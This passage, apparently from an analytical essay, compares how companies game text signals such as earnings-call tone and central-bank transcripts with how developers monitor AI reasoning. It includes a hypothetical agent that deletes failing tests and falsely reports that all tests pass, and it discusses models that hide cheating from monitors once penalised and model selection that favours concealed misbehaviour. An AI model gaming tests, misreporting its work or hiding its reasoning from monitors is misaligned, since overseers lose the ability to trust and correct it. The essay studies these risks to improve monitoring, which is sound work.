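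The program first learned from 220 million sentences how words relate to one another. Azimi and Agrawal then labelled 8,000 sentences by hand as positive, neutral or negative, and trained a neural network on them. It classified sentences with 90% accuracy, compared with about 45% for word counts. The program could judge tone accurately even if tone had nothing to do with a company's prospects, but Azimi and Agrawal also found that positive sentences predicted higher profitability over the next year, nearly as well as negative sentences predicted lower profitability. Most earlier studies had found little information in positive wording, and it seems this was partly because their methods misread it.

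Neither study shows that the gain would last once companies knew about the new method. García and colleagues published their lists and code, so a manager can now check a script for "issue" as easily as an annual report for "loss". A fund can respond by retraining its program on the latest calls, which isn't possible with a fixed list. But within a few years of BERT's release, companies had already changed their text in ways that a sentence-reading model detected, and no method of reading can recover news that a company has left out.

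### Rules that anticipate gaming

A reader can also expect gaming from the start and rely more on signals that are hard to fake. Suppose a fund estimates companies' prospects, which have a variance of 1, from two signals. The word count in the annual report has an error variance of ¼. The tone of managers' live answers is noisier, with an error variance of 1, but the example assumes for simplicity that managers can't game it.

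The fund gives the word count a weight of b and the live answers a weight of c. Companies respond by shifting their word count by 2bg, where g is gaming ability, measured from its average. It has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to prospects. If all the errors are independent, the fund's average squared error is

$$(1-b-c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}b^2 + c^2 + 4b^4$$

The last term comes from gaming. It grows with the fourth power of b because a higher weight makes companies game more and makes the fund rely more on the gamed number.

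| Rule | b | c | Error if nobody games | Error if companies respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to text from before any gaming | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Chosen to allow for gaming | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Ignores the word count | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A fund that always guessed the average would have an error of 1, so gaming makes the first rule almost worthless. The second rule halves the weight on the word count and doubles the weight on live answers. It is somewhat less accurate than the first if nobody games, but it loses very little more accuracy when companies respond.

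To choose these weights, the fund has to know how far companies would shift the word count for a given reward, which is the 2 in the formula. It can't estimate this from old reports, because nobody was gaming the word count when they were written. The fund would have to reward different features for different companies and measure how much each feature changed. A lender or an online platform that writes its own rules could run that experiment, but a single investment fund has little control over what the market rewards.

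An AI developer has much more control. It could train copies of a model with penalties based on different kinds of evidence of cheating, such as phrases in the reasoning or changes to protected files. A separate test would then show how quickly each kind stopped revealing cheating, and the developer could give more weight in its monitoring to the kinds that kept working longest. Text would still be difficult, because a model can rephrase a passage in so many ways that the experiment is bound to miss some easy ones.

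### Comparing texts about the same event

A company usually announces its quarterly results in a press release and discusses them in an earnings call a few hours before or after. Tabatabaei (2025), in *Mixed Messages*, compared the tone of the two for companies in the S&P 500 index from 2006 to 2023. The measure uses the LM dictionary:

$$\text{tone} = \frac{P - N}{P + N}$$

where P is the number of positive words and N the number of negative ones. A release with 30 positive and 40 negative words scores −0.14, and a call with 60 positive and 30 negative words scores +0.33. One is below zero and the other above it, so this pair would count as inconsistent.

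After inconsistent announcements, share prices drifted down for about two months. Insiders sold more shares than usual in the week after the announcement, and the companies tended to have lower profitability and slower revenue growth later. Trading volume was lower and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, which Tabatabaei takes as a sign that investors found the news ambiguous and waited. If they had simply disagreed about it, they should have traded more.

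When Amazon reported its results for the second quarter of 2013, for example, its press release promoted new products and partnerships. The managers' presentation on the call left these out and was more negative, though the underlying figures were the same. Amazon's shares rose at first and then slid over the next quarter.

But tonal inconsistency is too common to be a useful warning by itself. Tabatabaei compared releases with managers' presentations and found that more than 17,000 of 29,583 pairs were inconsistent. Most of these combined a negative release with a positive presentation. That may largely reflect a difference between the two kinds of document, since only 36% of releases were positive overall, compared with about 90% of calls. The results were especially strong in the 954 pairs (about 3% of the total) that, like Amazon's, combined a positive release with a negative presentation.

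Tabatabaei argues that managers create the inconsistency deliberately. Companies were more likely to show it when they were doing badly and when uncertainty was high, which supports this. A placebo test is less convincing. Tabatabaei had a language model write a press release from each call transcript, and these matched the tone of the calls much better than the real releases did. But a release written from a transcript would resemble it whatever the managers intended. The test also shows that a company could defeat the comparison by having a language model draft both texts in the same tone.

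#### The equivalent for an AI agent

An AI agent leaves at least three records of a task: its reasoning, a log of its actions and its final report. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that fails two tests. The agent reports that every test now passes. The log shows that it deleted the two tests, and in its reasoning it wrote that it couldn't find the bug.

If the agent couldn't edit the log, the log is enough to show that the report is misleading. The agent's reasoning adds evidence about why it deleted the tests. The log can't provide that evidence, because an agent that believed the tests were out of date would have left the same log.

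Comparing an AI agent's reasoning with its report can be more useful than comparing a company's press release with its call script. The company writes both texts to impress investors, whereas graders and users judge the agent's report, and the developer may not have trained the reasoning to look good. If training shapes both to look good, the comparison loses its value because they will agree whether or not the agent behaved well.

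Harmless differences will be common here too, because a good report leaves out dead ends. A monitor that flagged every difference between reasoning and report would raise far too many alarms, so it would do better to look for statements in the report that the log contradicts. Developers should also be careful about rewarding consistency. When UK AISI penalised mismatches between reasoning and output, the model's reasoning became accurate, but the model kept cheating.

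### Taking early deliberation off the record

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, used to record its meetings to help prepare the minutes and then delete the recordings. After this came up in Parliament in March 2014, the Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, whether it should publish transcripts.

For *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh (2014) listened to recordings of the committee's two-day meetings and found that the two days were quite different. On the first day, members tested explanations for the economic data, interrupted one another and seemed willing to change their minds. On the second day, each member explained and defended a position, sometimes choosing data that supported it.

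Warsh concluded that publishing transcripts of the second day would do little harm, because members were already making formal speeches, but that publishing transcripts of the first could have a "chilling effect". He recommended that the Bank stop recording the first day, cover that day's arguments more fully in the minutes, and publish transcripts of the second day after five to ten years.

The Bank of England announced its reforms on the day it published the review (Bank of England, 2014). The new policy took effect in March 2015, according to the London School of Economics. The Bank chose to delay the release of transcripts by eight years, so the first were due in March 2023, according to The Independent.

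This protects the discussion but gives outside readers less information. Members agree the wording of the minutes line by line, so historians will see the first day's arguments only in a version the whole committee has approved. Researchers also can't check whether the policy works. The Fed's secret transcripts allowed them to compare private debate with debate on the record, but the Bank deleted its old recordings and makes no new ones of the first day. If members moved more of their real arguments to the first day, the second day's transcripts wouldn't show it.

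#### Proposals at the Federal Reserve in 2026

Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, has suggested something similar there. In a 2023 interview, reported in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), he proposed recording only a final "decision round", where members explain their votes. He said that members on tape "instinctively tend to hedge their bets" because they don't want hindsight to prove them wrong.

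Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair who was on its staff when it first decided how to handle the transcripts, told Reuters that publishing them had impeded discussion "to some extent" but had also made members prepare more. He added that recent chairs have also reduced spontaneity by consulting members before meetings. If so, ending the recordings might not restore open debate. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed, warned that ending them would make people suspicious about how the Fed reached its decisions.

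Ellen Meade, whose records of spoken dissent were the basis for several of the Fed studies, discussed the idea with Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*. Speculating about what Warsh might do, she thought he would probably need the committee's agreement and would have to consult Congress. She also doubted that the meetings needed fixing, since members with prepared statements can still debate. In June, Warsh announced that one of five task forces would review the Fed's communications, and said he hoped most or all of them would finish by the end of the year (Reuters, *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*, 2026).

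The Fed will also reduce the number of meetings at which it sets interest rates, from eight in 2026 to seven in 2027 and six in 2028. Gerlach (2026) explains in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* that the other meetings will deal with broader strategy. Under the distinction Warsh drew in London, those would be deliberative meetings and should not be recorded.

Robert Hetzel, a retired Richmond Fed economist, has called for the Fed to publish its transcripts sooner (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). In *A Fed Lost at Sea* (2026), he also proposes releasing the Tealbook, the staff's economic forecast, at the start of each FOMC meeting instead of about five years later. Members use this forecast as a common starting point, so releasing it earlier would let outsiders compare a decision with the evidence behind it.

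Hetzel reads the Tealbook for changes in language. In October 2016, the staff wrote that the economy was growing at a moderate rate. By December, just before the committee raised interest rates, they judged that it was running slightly above its sustainable level. The staff wrote those sentences knowing that the public wouldn't see them for years. If traders could read each Tealbook on the day of the meeting, they would look for similar changes, and the staff would have good reason to choose their words more carefully.

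### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

AI developers can record all of a model's reasoning and have a monitor read it without letting the monitor affect the model's reward. A committee can't do this, because members who know that someone will read the transcript can anticipate how it will affect their careers. The Fed waits five years to publish its transcripts, which delays those effects but doesn't remove them.

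OpenAI says it avoids direct pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both exposed reasoning to graders by accident. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended a similar practice as an industry norm. It advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal, and to avoid training it for any purpose other than better outputs and actions.

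A developer that follows this advice may still put indirect pressure on the reasoning through the model's outputs, so researchers have proposed using separate models for reasoning and output, or applying output penalties only to output tokens. A model can also learn about monitors from ordinary text. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behaviour by training it on documents about what graders reward, so published descriptions of monitoring might also affect a model trained on them. Most models tested before GPT-6 Astra had little control over the form of their reasoning, which limited how they could use such knowledge.

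The Frontier Model Forum also declines to recommend that developers publish their models' internal reasoning. If customers and journalists could read it, developers might feel pressure to clean it up. The Bank of England makes the same argument for its first day, and the drawback is also the same: outsiders have to take the developer's word for what the reasoning contains. Keeping the reasoning private also suits companies that would rather not show it to competitors.

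To make up for some of this, the Forum wants developers to run standard tests of monitorability and report the results when they release a model. Outsiders learn much less from a test result than they would from the reasoning, but reporting the result puts less pressure on the text.

The Forum presents its advice as one consideration among many. It accepts that process supervision, which scores the reasoning as well as the result, might improve safety more than it harms monitoring. Rewarding sound reasoning steps might make a model behave better but make its reasoning harder to trust. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the behaviour improves, which the developer would need to judge from evidence other than the reasoning.

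### Acting on what the monitor finds

If nobody acts on a monitor's findings, the monitor creates no pressure to change the text, but it also doesn't stop any misbehaviour. Developers therefore have to decide which decisions the findings should affect.

| What the developer does after an alarm | What this can prevent | How it can affect the text |
|---|---|---|
| Records the case for research | Nothing directly | No effect through training |
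| Blocks the action or alerts a person | That particular act | The agent may try again with different wording |
| Removes the loophole from the training tasks | Further practice of that trick | Loopholes that the monitor misses remain |
| Rejects this version of the model and keeps another | The release of a model that looks bad | Favours versions whose reasoning reveals less |
| Reduces the reward | Some of the misbehaviour | Favours misbehaviour that the reasoning doesn't mention |

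Blocking an action is a reasonable compromise, since the block doesn't affect the model after the session ends. Filtering attempts this way kept cheating low in Baker and colleagues' experiment, but it can require many attempts at each task. Filtering also becomes a form of training if the developer later uses the accepted attempts as examples for a new model.

#### Choosing between models

Rejecting a model because of its monitor results looks safer than penalising its reasoning, because nobody has trained on the monitor's verdicts. It can still favour a model that hides misbehaviour. Suppose a developer has three versions of a model:

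| Version | Tasks with misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour the monitor catches | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9.0% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| C | 4% | 90% | 3.6% |

If the developer keeps the version with the fewest alarms, it will choose B, although C misbehaves less than half as often. The developer could avoid this mistake by separately measuring the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches (the third column), using tasks where misbehaviour can be established without reading the reasoning. Dividing B's 3% alarm rate by its 30% catch rate gives its true misbehaviour rate of 10%. This works only if the monitor catches misbehaviour about as often on the test tasks as it does elsewhere.

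The Frontier Model Forum recommends using monitorability scores to guide decisions about algorithms, data and architectures. For example, a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Using the scores this way would have helped here, because B would have scored badly. But a developer that makes many such choices is selecting for high scores on those tests, and the scores could rise without monitorability improving for other kinds of misbehaviour.

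Selection usually puts much weaker pressure on a model than reinforcement learning does. A developer who picks one of eight versions exerts at most three bits of influence, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers, while a reward can shape the model a little after each of millions of attempts. But the influence of selection accumulates if each new model starts from the version the developer last kept.

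A developer can hold back one monitor, as Anwar and colleagues held back a third test in their programming exercise, and use it only to decide whether to release a finished model. This works best the first time. If the model fails and the developer retrains it until it passes, the developer is now using the monitor to select a model. Suppose every version has a hidden problem and an independent 10% chance of passing by luck. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 65%. A developer that reports a pass should also report how many versions it tested.
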